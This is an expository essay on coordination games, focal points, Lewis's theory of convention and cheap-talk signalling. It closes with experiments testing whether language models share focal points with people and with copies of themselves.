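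People also seem less willing to follow a good rule when doing so means giving up a larger prize. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with three equilibria, two of which differed only in their labels. The third was always best for a team that had no way to choose between the other two. Team reasoning was more common when the third equilibrium paid the players more equally than the others did, and less common when both players would have earned more by matching on either of the others.

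In Hu and colleagues' example, the lever that pays 0.9 stands out but pays less than the others. van Elten and Penczynski included a similar small game. Matching on the left or right slice of a pie paid each side 6, and matching on the bottom slice paid 5. If everyone chose at random between the left and right slices, they would average only 3. Only about a quarter of the students chose the bottom slice, and two students paired at random would earn about 2.5 each on average. Most chose the left slice, apparently hoping to match on one of the larger prizes. One explained that people usually prefer the option mentioned first. So people do not reliably choose the option that Other-Play recommends, partly because they look for labels that could help them match on a larger prize.

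### When labels and payoffs pull apart

Schelling expected focal points to work even when the players prefer different solutions. Since both lose if they fail to match, he reasoned, they have to accept whatever clue they are given: "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal". Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested this in a game with two options called X and Y. In one version, a match on either option paid both players 5. In the others, X paid slightly or much more to one player, and Y paid correspondingly more to the other. van Elten and Penczynski repeated the games with their teams. The table gives the chance that a random pair, with one side from each role, would match:

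| Payoffs to the two sides from a match | Crawford and colleagues | van Elten and Penczynski |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 64% | 93% |
| 5 and 5.1 | 38% | 49% |
| 5 and 6 | 46% | 49% |
| 5 and 10 | 47% | 50% |

Players who chose by tossing coins would match 50 per cent of the time. With equal payoffs, X worked as a focal point, especially in the repeat study, where 96 per cent suggested it. A payoff difference of 0.1 was enough to remove X's advantage, even though the players had very little to gain from their preferred option compared with what they lost by not matching. If they had all ignored the difference and chosen X, everyone would have received at least 5.

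Level-k theory can explain the collapse. Suppose Y pays Alice a little more, X pays Bob a little more, and each assumes that an unthinking partner would choose the option that pays that partner more. A level-1 Alice expects Bob to choose X, so she chooses X. A level-1 Bob expects Alice to choose Y, so he chooses Y, and they fail to coordinate. At level 2 they both switch and fail again. They match only if one is at an odd level and the other at an even one. The rule "choose what is better for me" is equally available to both players, but it leads them to different options, just as "name your birthday" would usually lead two people to name different dates.

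The messages that van Elten and Penczynski collected fit this explanation. When payoffs were equal, students treated X as the natural choice in 48 of the 56 messages in which they may have been thinking about the other side. When payoffs differed by 0.1, they did so in only 9 of 92 such messages, even though the two letters were the same. In 70 of the 92, they started from the idea that players would be drawn to their own higher payoff.

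Adding a second set of labels may also make coordination harder, because it gives players another way to single out an option and they may not agree on which set to use. Crawford and colleagues tested a game with three pie slices and equal payoffs, in which the bottom slice differed from the others in position and colour. They found that 94 per cent of players chose it, giving an 89 per cent chance of a match. In the repeat study, each slice also carried a symbol for technical reasons, and the chance of a match was only 44 per cent. The bottom slice was chosen by 55 per cent of students, and the left one, which had a dollar sign, by 37 per cent. Van Elten and Penczynski doubt that the meaning of the dollar sign was responsible, since only about a dozen students mentioned it. Other parts of the procedure had also changed, so the extra symbols are only a possible cause.

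The conflict between labels and payoffs is milder when both players prefer the same solution but the other solution has the more salient label. Bodoff studied 31 such choices between two words, always with equal payoffs for both players. In one pair, "Europe" and "night", guessers thought that a person just picking a word was somewhat more likely to pick "Europe". A match on "Europe" paid 87 points and a match on "night" paid 109. Of the first 18 players who tried to coordinate, 94 per cent chose "night".

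The other pairs gave similar results. Across all of them, a model in which people looked only at the payoffs accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in choices. Bodoff then reduced the payoff differences, so that "night" paid 90 against 87 for "Europe", and ran the game with 20 new players. The same model still did best, at 70 per cent of the variation. Choosing the higher payoff leads both players to the same word here, unlike in the X and Y game, so a small difference in payoffs helped them to coordinate.

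The results changed when players saw a picture above the two words, which a focus group had originally suggested as descriptions of it. Players generally chose the word that fitted the picture better, even if its payoff was lower. A model based only on labels now accounted for 56 per cent of the variation, while predictions based only on payoffs correlated negatively with players' choices (−0.58). In the best model, which accounted for 62 per cent, players chose the better-fitting word unless the two words were within about 13 per cent of each other in salience, in which case they chose the word with the higher payoff.

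For one picture, the words were "giraffe", which guessers rated 87 out of 100 for fit, and "Africa", which they rated 62. A match on "giraffe" was worth 56 and a match on "Africa" was worth 86. If p is the chance that Bob says "giraffe", Alice should say it too when 56p is greater than 86(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.61. In a case like this, choosing the better-fitting word is reasonable only if a player is fairly confident that the partner will too.

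The players may simply have been trying to describe the pictures correctly. Bodoff replies that they all knew their reward depended only on matching. They may still have described the pictures accurately out of habit, but a strategic player who expected that habit in a partner would then have a reason to choose the better description, as level-k theory proposes. The result is harder to explain by team reasoning, because a team could have guaranteed a match by always choosing the higher payoff, whereas two people may disagree about which word fits a picture better.

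## Conventions and the meaning of messages

Drivers on narrow roads have to coordinate every day, unlike two strangers who have to meet once in New York. The drivers rarely need to look for a clue about what the other will do, because each country has a convention about which side to drive on. The philosopher David Lewis, building on Schelling's work, analysed conventions in his book *Convention* (1969) and used them to explain how a signal such as a lantern, and eventually a word, can come to mean something.

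### Lewis's definition

For Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. It keeps itself going because nobody has a reason to depart from it while the others follow it. His definition has five clauses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) sets out. A regularity of behaviour, such as swerving left, is a convention in a population if, whenever members of the population face the situation,

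1. everyone conforms to the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as at least all but one do;
5. everyone would prefer that everyone conform to some other, incompatible regularity, as long as at least all but one conformed to that.

All of this must also be common knowledge, which roughly means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

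Clauses 1 and 2 describe what drivers do and the expectation that makes it worth doing. Clause 3 limits the definition to situations in which people's interests largely agree. Clause 4 goes beyond Nash equilibrium, which concerns only each driver's own choice, by also covering what each driver wants the others to do. If all but one of a country's drivers swerve left, everyone would rather the last one did too. Clause 5 requires a convention to be arbitrary. A country whose drivers all swerve left could have managed equally well with right. Everyone eats and sleeps, but these are not conventions because they have no such alternative.

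Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow for exceptions. The philosopher Tyler Burge questioned a different part of it, the requirement that people know about the alternatives. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Lewis's definition excludes their language because they don't know that another would serve them as well, but Burge thought it was plainly conventional. If he is right, people can follow a convention while thinking it is the only natural way to do things.

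### Two perfect codes

Lewis's example of a signalling problem comes from the American War of Independence. A sexton can see whether the British troops are staying at home, coming by land or coming by sea. He hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry, and Paul Revere decides what to do based on how many he sees. Any one-to-one pairing of the three signals with the three situations would work if both men used it, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 equally good codes.

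The smallest interesting case has two situations, two signals and two responses. It is Cat and Dog with only the bulb and the guess, and a payoff of 1 if Bob is right and 0 if he is wrong. Alice has four strategies, because she can do either of two things for each animal, and Bob has four for the same reason. The table gives their average payoff:

| | Bob: cat if on, dog if off | Bob: dog if on, cat if off | Bob: always cat | Bob: always dog |
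|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: on for cat, off for dog | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Alice: on for dog, off for cat | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Alice: always on | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Alice: always off | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two cells with a 1 are the perfect codes. Each is an equilibrium, and each would satisfy Lewis's definition if a population used it regularly and knew that it did. Swapping "cat" and "dog" turns one code into the other and leaves the payoffs unchanged, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer either.

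Making one animal more common would not break the tie between the codes. If Alice sees a cat 70 per cent of the time, both codes still score 1. The tie breaks only if one signal also lowers the score more than the other. Suppose that turning the bulb on lowers the score by 0.1. Using "on" for cats then lowers the average score by 0.07 and using it for dogs lowers it by 0.03, so the players do better to use "on" for the rarer animal. Hasida explains the use of pronouns in the same way in *Issues in Communication Game*. After "Fred scolded Max", readers take "He was angry with the man" to mean that Fred was angry with Max, because Fred is the more likely topic and "he" takes less effort than "the man". In Cat and Dog, neither signal lowers the score and the animals are equally likely, so the players can't choose a code this way.

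### Precedent, salience and common knowledge

Lewis thought people might arrive at one of several solutions by chance, by agreement, or because it stood out from the start. Once they have used it successfully, the precedent makes it stand out more, and eventually everyone expects everyone else to follow it. Salience therefore helps explain both how a convention begins and why it lasts. Gilbert's objection applies to both explanations, since a precedent gives Alice a reason to follow it only if she expects Bob to do the same.

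Common knowledge was meant to secure that expectation, but it seems a very demanding requirement. Large societies have many conventions, but Binmore (2008) points out in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?* that almost nothing could become common knowledge in such societies on the usual mathematical definition.

In 2003, Cubitt and Sugden, in *Common knowledge, salience and convention*, argued that later game theorists had overlooked much of what Lewis had said. Their reconstruction starts with a fact that is open to everyone, and with the reasoning it supports, instead of an endless list of things people know. Suppose Alice and Bob have sat together through twenty games in which "on" went with a cat. This can be a basis for common knowledge that "on" will mean cat next time if

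- each has reason to believe that the twenty games happened as they did;
- the games give each of them reason to believe that the other has reason to believe this too;
- the games give each of them reason to expect that "on" will mean cat again.

Alice must also be able to assume that Bob draws the same conclusions from the twenty games as she does. She then has reason to believe that Bob expects "on" to mean cat, that he has reason to believe she expects it, and so on. She can continue this reasoning as far as she likes, but she doesn't have to. On this account, Lewis's theory concerns the reasons people have, so it doesn't require anyone to hold infinitely many beliefs. Other scholars think Lewis's theory differs less from later theories than Cubitt and Sugden suggest.

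The argument relies heavily on the assumption that Bob draws the same conclusions. As in Goyal and Janssen's puzzle about "top" and "tottom", the twenty games also fit the rule "on means cat for twenty games, then dog". Precedents work for people because people hardly ever consider such rules, but that comes from how people generalise and doesn't follow from the games.

### Codes that arise by learning

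The philosopher Brian Skyrms doubted that a code needs any of this. He used replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which a strategy spreads if it does better than the population's average and declines if it does worse, without anyone having to reason about anyone else.

Suppose 55 per cent of a population read "on" as cat and 45 per cent read it as dog. Each member uses the same reading to send and to receive, and members meet at random. A correct guess scores 1 point, so members of the majority average 0.55 and members of the minority 0.45. In a simple version of the model, a reading's share of the next generation is proportional to its present share multiplied by its average score. The majority then grows from 55 to 60 per cent, then to 69, 83 and 96 per cent. If the other reading had started with 55 per cent, it would have taken over in the same way. Skyrms wrote that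 which code wins is "a matter of chance, not of salience".

Experiments suggest that people can develop a shared code from messages that have no prior meaning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games* (1998), Blume, DeJong and colleagues had people play signalling games repeatedly with such messages. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) summarises the result as small populations developing conventions of meaning fairly quickly, and extends it to a wider variety of games. Blume and colleagues also found that players settled on a meaning sooner when they had fewer messages to choose from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later experiments with small groups fit the predictions of replicator dynamics well.

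The economist Robert Sugden replied that models of learning cannot replace salience, because they already assume it in a less obvious form. To learn from past rounds, players need shared standards for which rounds count as the same and which pattern to carry forward. In the model above, every player already sorts the signals into "on" and "off". A player who sorted them into "changed since last time" and "unchanged" would learn something different from the same history.

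Skyrms and Sugden could both be right, since their claims are about different things. In Skyrms's model, a population can settle on one of two codes even if neither stands out at the start. Sugden argues that the learners must already classify their experience alike. Either way, the learners need a history together. Agents meeting for the first time have no shared history, so anything they share must come from elsewhere. Two speakers of English, for example, already share a whole language.

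### Cheap talk and the equilibrium of silence

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing, bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. Alice's bulb fits this description, as do most ordinary remarks. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate what such messages can achieve with a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks that each is equally likely, and has to give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally's payoff comes first:

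| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally and Rayco both want Sally to have the job that suits her. She has no reason to lie, so she can tell Rayco her ability and Rayco can believe her.

However, this is only one equilibrium among many, because other codes would also put Sally in the right job if Rayco understood them. Sally could say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low. She could even say "my ability is low" when it is high and vice versa, as long as Rayco reversed her words again. Farrell and Rabin compare this reversal to the experience of visitors to Greece, where the word for "yes" is *ne*, which can sound like "no".

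In another equilibrium, nobody communicates anything. Suppose Rayco ignores whatever Sally says. It then does best to give her the undemanding job, which is worth 3/2 on average, compared with 1/2 for the demanding one. Sally loses nothing by talking at random, and if she does, Rayco is right to ignore her. Neither can gain by changing alone. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. In the table for Alice and Bob, the combination of "always on" and "always cat" is an example.

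### Farrell's case for literal meaning

Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd in a case like Sally's. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of what they hear, then ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead them. If Sally would like the demanding job whatever her ability, she may fail to convince Rayco, but Rayco will still understand her. Game theorists call this assumption a rich language, meaning that the players have words for what they want to convey and that their messages may be disbelieved but are always understood.

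In *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, Farrell (1993) turned this into a test for equilibria. He calls a message a neologism if nobody sends it in the equilibrium being tested. Players can't have learned its meaning from its use in the game, but they can understand it literally if they share a language. A neologism is credible if the senders it describes would gain from being believed and no other sender would. An equilibrium passes the test if no credible neologism exists.

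Babbling fails the test in Sally's case. If her ability is high, she gets 0 from the undemanding job but would get 2 if Rayco believed the message "my ability is high". If her ability is low, she gets 1 from the undemanding job and would get 0 if Rayco believed this message. Sally therefore wants to send it only if it is true, so Rayco should believe it.

The test can also count against revealing everything. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco, it hires her to do that task and she gets 2. If Rayco learns nothing, its best choice is to make her a manager, which gives her 3. "I won't tell you" is then credible, because Sally gains from saying it whichever task is worth doing. An equilibrium in which she always reveals the task could survive only if Rayco interpreted her refusal as pointing to one of the tasks.

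The most important objection to Farrell's test for Alice and Bob is that it gives players a reason to communicate but not to use words in their ordinary sense. Literal meaning applies only to messages that nobody sends, and Lai and Lim (2018) note in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* that the language players do use remains arbitrary. If Sally and Rayco both reverse the meanings of "high" and "low", she still always gets the right job, so no unused message could make her better off, and the reversed code passes the test just as plain English does. Lai and Lim also note that some games have no equilibrium that passes, and that the theory doesn't fully explain why an unused message with the right meaning should always be available.

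*Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) builds a pre-existing language into the definition of equilibrium. Unlike earlier proposals, this definition predicts which messages the players will use, and its predictions depend on how far the players share the language.

Robert Aumann raised another difficulty, which is that the listener may have no reason to believe a message. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would therefore say "I plan to hunt stag" whatever her plan, and Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from the message. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talking would still help. The problem doesn't arise in Cat and Dog,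 because Alice and Bob always receive the same payoff.

### Experiments that vary the meaning of messages

Lai and Lim tested Farrell's idea with messages in ordinary language and then with meaningless symbols. A sender was one of two equally likely types, and the receiver chose one of three actions. Two actions each suited a different type, and the third was a compromise that was the receiver's best choice without any information. A sender who revealed their type could expect 20 points. In the first game, the compromise gave either type 30, so both would gain by hiding their type. In the second, it gave one type 50 and the other 10, so only one would gain.

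A message such as "I could be either" is therefore credible in the first game but not in the second. The results broadly supported Farrell. When the equilibrium in which senders reveal their type passed his test, people played it more often. Senders departed from it roughly where the theory predicted, and receivers' choices suggested that they understood why senders did so.

In the second part of the experiment, groups began with two meaningless symbols, and Lai and Lim added a third halfway through. By then, the first two symbols had acquired distinct meanings in most groups. The third symbol was less likely to disrupt these meanings in the game where full revelation passed the test. But play varied more between groups than it had with ordinary words, which suggests that literal meaning makes play more uniform.

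In *Evolution of Communication with Partial Common Interest*, Blume, DeJong and colleagues (2001) studied games where the players' interests only partly agreed, using both meaningless messages and messages with established meanings. They found that neither Farrell's test nor the other selection criteria they examined were reliable across all the games.

In *Fragile Meaning* (2024), the players agreed about the best action in every situation. Messages with an obvious meaning were sometimes available, but players could not be sure when. Using those messages in their obvious sense was still an equilibrium, and it gave both sides their highest possible payoff. But the players' behaviour was closer to another equilibrium, in which receivers ignored messages. This tendency was stronger when the action receivers would take if they ignored the message was the best choice for a wider range of beliefs.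 So players can lose the benefit of a shared meaning because they are unsure that they share it. Bob is in a similar position when he stops for 0.5, even though he and Alice would have read the bulb the same way.

In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) used announcements in experimental markets to produce the first direct evidence that sunspots can determine market outcomes. Economists call an event a sunspot if it has no bearing on the value of what people trade but can affect prices because traders expect each other to react to it. Duffy and Fisher found that traders need a common understanding of what the announcement means. Wording could matter because, if a market can settle at a high or a low price, the word "high" indicates one of the two outcomes, while a word such as "sunshine" leaves traders to wonder how the others will interpret it.

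The announcements always influenced the outcome in a call market, where traders submit bids and offers without seeing anyone else's. They did so only occasionally in a double auction, where traders can watch bids and offers as they arrive. Duffy and Fisher attribute the difference to how fast information flows. Traders who can observe one another have less need for an outside signal. Alice and Bob are more like traders in the call market, because neither sees any of the other's reasoning until it is too late to adjust.

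### Sharing words without sharing a code

The arguments for literal meaning apply to Sally because her messages are sentences about her ability. They don't apply to Alice, who can only signal Bob with a light bulb, because "on" has no literal meaning that concerns animals. They would apply if she could send him the word "cat".

In 1975 Lewis proposed that a population uses a language if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. Speakers try to say only what is true in it, and hearers believe what they say. If Alice and Bob both speak English, this convention covers what Bob should believe when Alice says "There is a cat here". For Bob to know what to believe when a bulb lights up, they would need a second convention, which English speakers don't have.

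A language lets people set up new conventions easily. Myerson, in *Focal coordination and language in human evolution*, observes that people with a language can make any equilibrium focal by describing it and recommending that everyone follow it. Alice could set the convention with one sentence before the game, such as "I'll turn the light on if it's a cat." Without that sentence, Alice and Bob can understand every word of the rules and still have no convention for which animal the light stands for.

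Hayler and colleagues give an example from a game between two language models in which a lit bulb could mean either cat or dog. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" meant cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took a lit bulb as a kind of active warning, so "on" meant dog. Neither was wrong about the meaning of a word. Anyone who speaks English could correct Bob if he called a dog a cat, but when he read "on" as dog, he was mistaken only about what Alice meant by it.

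Players may also understand the words themselves differently. Crescenzi (2022), in *Coordination through ambiguous language*, imagines a central banker who promises to keep interest rates constant if growth is "sustained". Suppose one firm counts growth above 2 per cent as sustained and another requires 3 per cent. If growth is 2.5 per cent, the firms will expect different interest rates despite hearing the same promise. "Cat" and "dog" are much less vague than "sustained", so such a difference in interpretation is unlikely to explain a failure in Cat and Dog.

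### Four ways to link a signal to its object

Even without a convention for light bulbs, something about a signal may suggest what it stands for. It helps to distinguish four kinds of link:

| Link | A signal that could stand for the cat | A change that could break the link |
|---|---|---|
| identity | a card with the word "cat" on it | one player's card is in a language the other can't read |
| similarity | a picture of a tiger, when the alternative is a wolf | the players compare colours instead of species |
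| association | a saucer of milk, when the alternative is a bone | the players have different background knowledge |
| order | the first of two blank cards, because "cat" comes before "dog" | one player sees the cards or the animals in another order |

When the link is identity, the signal and the object have the same label, so players need very little beyond the word. When it is similarity, they have to agree on which features count. Association leaves more room for disagreement, because most things are associated with many others. Players might associate a lit bulb with a warning, and therefore with a barking dog, but they might also associate it with a cat's eyes shining in the dark. They have to find the same association and expect each other to find it.

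Order differs from the other three because it usually depends on a label's form rather than its meaning. Replacing "cat" with "feline" barely changes the meaning, and a saucer of milk suggests either word equally well. But "cat" comes before "dog" in the alphabet and "feline" comes after it, so the replacement reverses a code based on alphabetical order. Rewriting "a cat or a dog" as "a dog or a cat" also reverses a code based on position in a list, although the meaning hasn't changed.

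Players also need to choose which order to use. Hayler and colleagues report that many of their code agents put cat before dog and on before off, which pairs "on" with the cat. They call this lexicographical ordering, although "off" comes before "on" in a dictionary. The agents may have followed the usual phrase "on or off", or the order of the options in the rules. Other agents treated off and on as the binary digits 0 and 1, which pairs "off" with the cat. This second code uses both association, which turns "off" into 0, and order, which matches 0 with the first animal.

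Hayler and colleagues use the word "semantic" both for alphabetical codes, including one that pairs the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2, and for a lever marked with a big red arrow in the description. That is reasonable if "semantic" covers everything that a description adds to the payoffs. But codes based on alphabetical order and codes based on meaning work under different conditions. Rewording can reverse a code based on order without affecting one based on meaning, as happens when Cat and Dog are translated into German. A code based on order also works with labels that mean almost nothing, such as A and C. So two models that coordinate by alphabetical order have not shown that they can use the meanings of words. Numbers are a partial exception, because their order is part of their meaning.

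## Whether language models share focal points

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they might share focal points. To test this, Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models each of 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of responses. When asked for any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that allowed a comparison.

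These requests did not mention a partner, so the answers show only primary salience. Part of the similarity seems to come from how developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In three families of open models, Parikh found that the largest shift towards the common answers came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Whether models can use this similarity when they need to match someone is a separate question.

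### People and models on the same questions

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people, 14 questions from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham. About 50 people had taken part in each city. A typical question lists Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, with a number of points beside each. The models received the same three kinds of instruction as the people: pick, guess and coordinate. For guess and coordinate, the prompt described the partner as "another LLM". Each question ran 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders.

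The main comparison pools the answers of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, all from 2025 or earlier. Under "pick", the models' answers agreed more than people's did, which is unsurprising because people with no reason to match choose what they like. The gap narrowed under "guess" and "coordinate". The models' answers agreed about as much as people's on the Amsterdam questions but clearly less on the Nottingham ones.

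The appendix gives exact averages for two pooled groups, one of three Llama models and one of two Qwen models. Each figure is a normalised coordination index, which is about 1 for random choice and 5 for complete agreement on a list of five options. The last two columns show the effect of a cultural prompt, which told the models they were in the city or came from it.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, cultural prompt | Qwen, cultural prompt |
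|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Within a family, then, the models did about as well as people or better, even on the Nottingham questions. (Elsewhere in the appendix, Aharon and colleagues write that people still beat single families there under "guess" and "coordinate", which is hard to square with these averages.)

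However, the index overstates coordination in small pools of models. Each person answered a question once, while each model answered it 90 times. In a pool of two models, about half of all randomly drawn pairs of answers therefore come from the same model. If one Qwen model always said "Saturday night" and the other always said "Monday morning", they would never match each other, but their pooled index would be about 0.5, or 2.5 after normalising, which is more than the people in Nottingham scored. In the pool of seven, only about one pair in seven comes from the same model, so the weaker Nottingham result from that pool is a better guide to how well a model would coordinate with an unfamiliar partner.

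### What stands out to a model

The largest gaps between people and models came from three of the Nottingham questions. On one of these, the list of days and times, people who were guessing or coordinating overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers.

Another list consisted of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, with an index of 2.88 under "coordinate". The models tended to choose whichever place was listed first.

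The third list was "win champagne", "win chocolate", "win money", "win nothing" and "win a trophy". These were only labels, since the points were listed separately. People who were coordinating nearly all chose money, which gave them an index of 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and had an index of 2.71, slightly below their 2.8 under "pick".

Models sometimes chose an option that was distinctive in a way people would be unlikely to notice. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly guessed 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. That rule helps two players coordinate only if both think of it.

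To look for a general pattern, Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the options by four properties that can make an option focal: being the only one with some feature, being the only one without it, being central, or being the most extreme. On the Nottingham questions, people's choices drew on most of these properties, but GPT-oss-120B's choices were concentrated on central options. This helps explain why the models did worse there, although the finding covers only one model and depends on GPT-5.2's judgement of which options are central.

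This experiment may make the models' habit of choosing the first option look worse than it is. The order of the options varied between runs, so two models that both chose the first option often named different things. But this variation was not stated in the prompt. If both players see the same list, choosing the first option is an excellent rule, and some models explained that another LLM would probably do so. They were relying on a label, position in the list, that they only seemed to share with their partner.

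### Prompts that change what stands out

Aharon and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. The first recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, and the second described the four properties and ranked them by priority. Neither improved coordination much in the pool of seven. The third, the cultural prompt, raised the pool's coordination to the human level or above in both cities. On the list of days and times, it led models to choose Saturday night almost every time, for an index of 4.74 under "coordinate".

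The simplest explanation for the gain from the cultural prompt is that it gives every model the same extra cue, which narrows the choice whether or not the models are trying to match a partner. Under "guess" and "coordinate", the prompt adds a setting and also replaces "another LLM" with a human partner from the city, so better reasoning about the partner might explain the gain there. But the "pick" version mentions no partner, and it helped about as much. It raised Qwen's index from 1.77 to 2.98 on the Amsterdam questions, and the index for days and times was 4.67.

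Models can also agree on an option that a human partner is unlikely to choose. When the prompt recommended an option unlike the others, models settled on Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. Their index under "coordinate" was 2.86, almost exactly the human figure, but people had settled on Florida, so a person and a model would rarely have matched. With "win money" and its alternatives, the same prompt led the models to choose "win nothing".

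Pooling people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B measures this problem directly. Under "coordinate", the mixed pool's index was lower than the index for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the cultural prompt, the differences shrank to 0.09 and 0.49.

Raising the reasoning setting of GPT-oss models from low to medium or high did not consistently improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option anyway. Under the cultural prompt with high reasoning, it chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league, and red, the club's colour. These are sensible associations with Nottingham, but they help only if the partner makes them too, and people had mostly chosen 2000 as the year.

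The results were similar in a game with partly opposed interests. In the Bargaining Table, two players each assign every disc on a board to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Giving each disc to the nearer player is an obvious rule. A language model paired with recorded human choices earned a joint total of about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. The larger GPT-oss model did much better than the smaller one, but again more reasoning made little difference.

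Aharon and colleagues also had models predict where missing hikers were found. Prompts about landmarks and likely movements reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres when the hiker had ended up near a salient feature, but did not reliably reduce it across all cases. This tests how well models predict people more than how well they coordinate, because a lost hiker is not usually choosing a place to match the searcher's guess.

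### Copies that have to match or differ

Two copies of one model should share more habits than any other pair. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model. The copies played once, simultaneously, with no communication. Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were large commercial systems, and the other 11 were open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

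The games gave each player two to ten options. A score of 0 means the copies did as well as in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, +1 is the best possible joint result and −1 the worst. Suppose there are two options, with a payoff of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Players who toss coins average 0.5, which scores 0. Copies that match three times out of four average 0.75, halfway from 0.5 to the maximum, so they score +0.5. If the two payoffs are swapped, the same behaviour scores −0.5.

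Sinishaw and colleagues found this kind of reversal. Models generally scored above 0 when they had to match, but several open models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5 when they had to differ. Knowing that its partner is a copy gives a player no way to decide which of them should take which option. The two commercial models did much better than most of the open ones in these games. They may have used some difference between the copies, since the experiment assigned one copy the role of Player 1 and the other the role of Player 2.

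A similar problem arises when both players want to match but prefer different options, as in the game with options X and Y that Crawford and colleagues gave to people. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in such a game.

Some of the good scores don't show that models share focal points. In a stag hunt, for example, the payoffs already distinguish the option that is best for both players. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the labels of the options so that a preference for the first one wouldn't look like coordination, but two copies that always choose the first option still match if they see the same order.

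The ability also weakened in larger groups. Some games had four to six copies divided into two teams, with two or three options each. The commercial models were left out of these games because of the cost. With three options, most of the open models scored below 0 in nearly every kind of game, including those that rewarded similar choices.

### An informal test with five companies' models

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simpler test with models from five companies: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each received 75 short prompts, such as "A capital in Europe". Each was told that other AI models would see the same prompt, and that it would earn a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. A model could earn up to 4 points per prompt.

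GPT-5 averaged 1.84 and the others between 1.64 and 1.71, so two models matched on average on about 43 per cent of the prompts. All five answered 7 to "A number between 1 and 10" and "pond" to "A minor lake". Four of the five answered "Springfield" to "A minor town in the USA". The models matched less often on vaguer prompts. Asked for "An AI model", Grok answered "Grok", which the other models had no particular reason to choose.

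The test has no human scores for comparison, and each model answered each prompt only once. A reader pointed out that some answers suggested confusion about the task. One model replied "and a poor man" to the prompt "A rich man", as if completing a phrase. Exact matching also counts the same answer in different words as a mismatch, which matters for prompts like "The funniest joke".

Another reader objected that the models were not coordinating: "it looks like shared bias, not mutual reasoning." The post's author replied that Claude's written reasoning covered what other models would choose and included the term "Schelling point", which was not in the prompt. But a model might mention its partners and still give the answer it would have given without them. The author acknowledged that a better test would also include prompts that don't mention a partner.

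### Shared habit or reasoning about the partner

Models might match because similar training has given them similar habits, or because they work out what their partner will do. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Comparison | If models only share habits | If models reason well about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| "pick" against "coordinate" | they give the same answers and agree equally often | they agree more under "coordinate", if necessary on answers that few would pick |
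| copies against mixed pairs | mixed pairs agree less, depending on how much their habits differ | mixed pairs also agree more when asked to coordinate |
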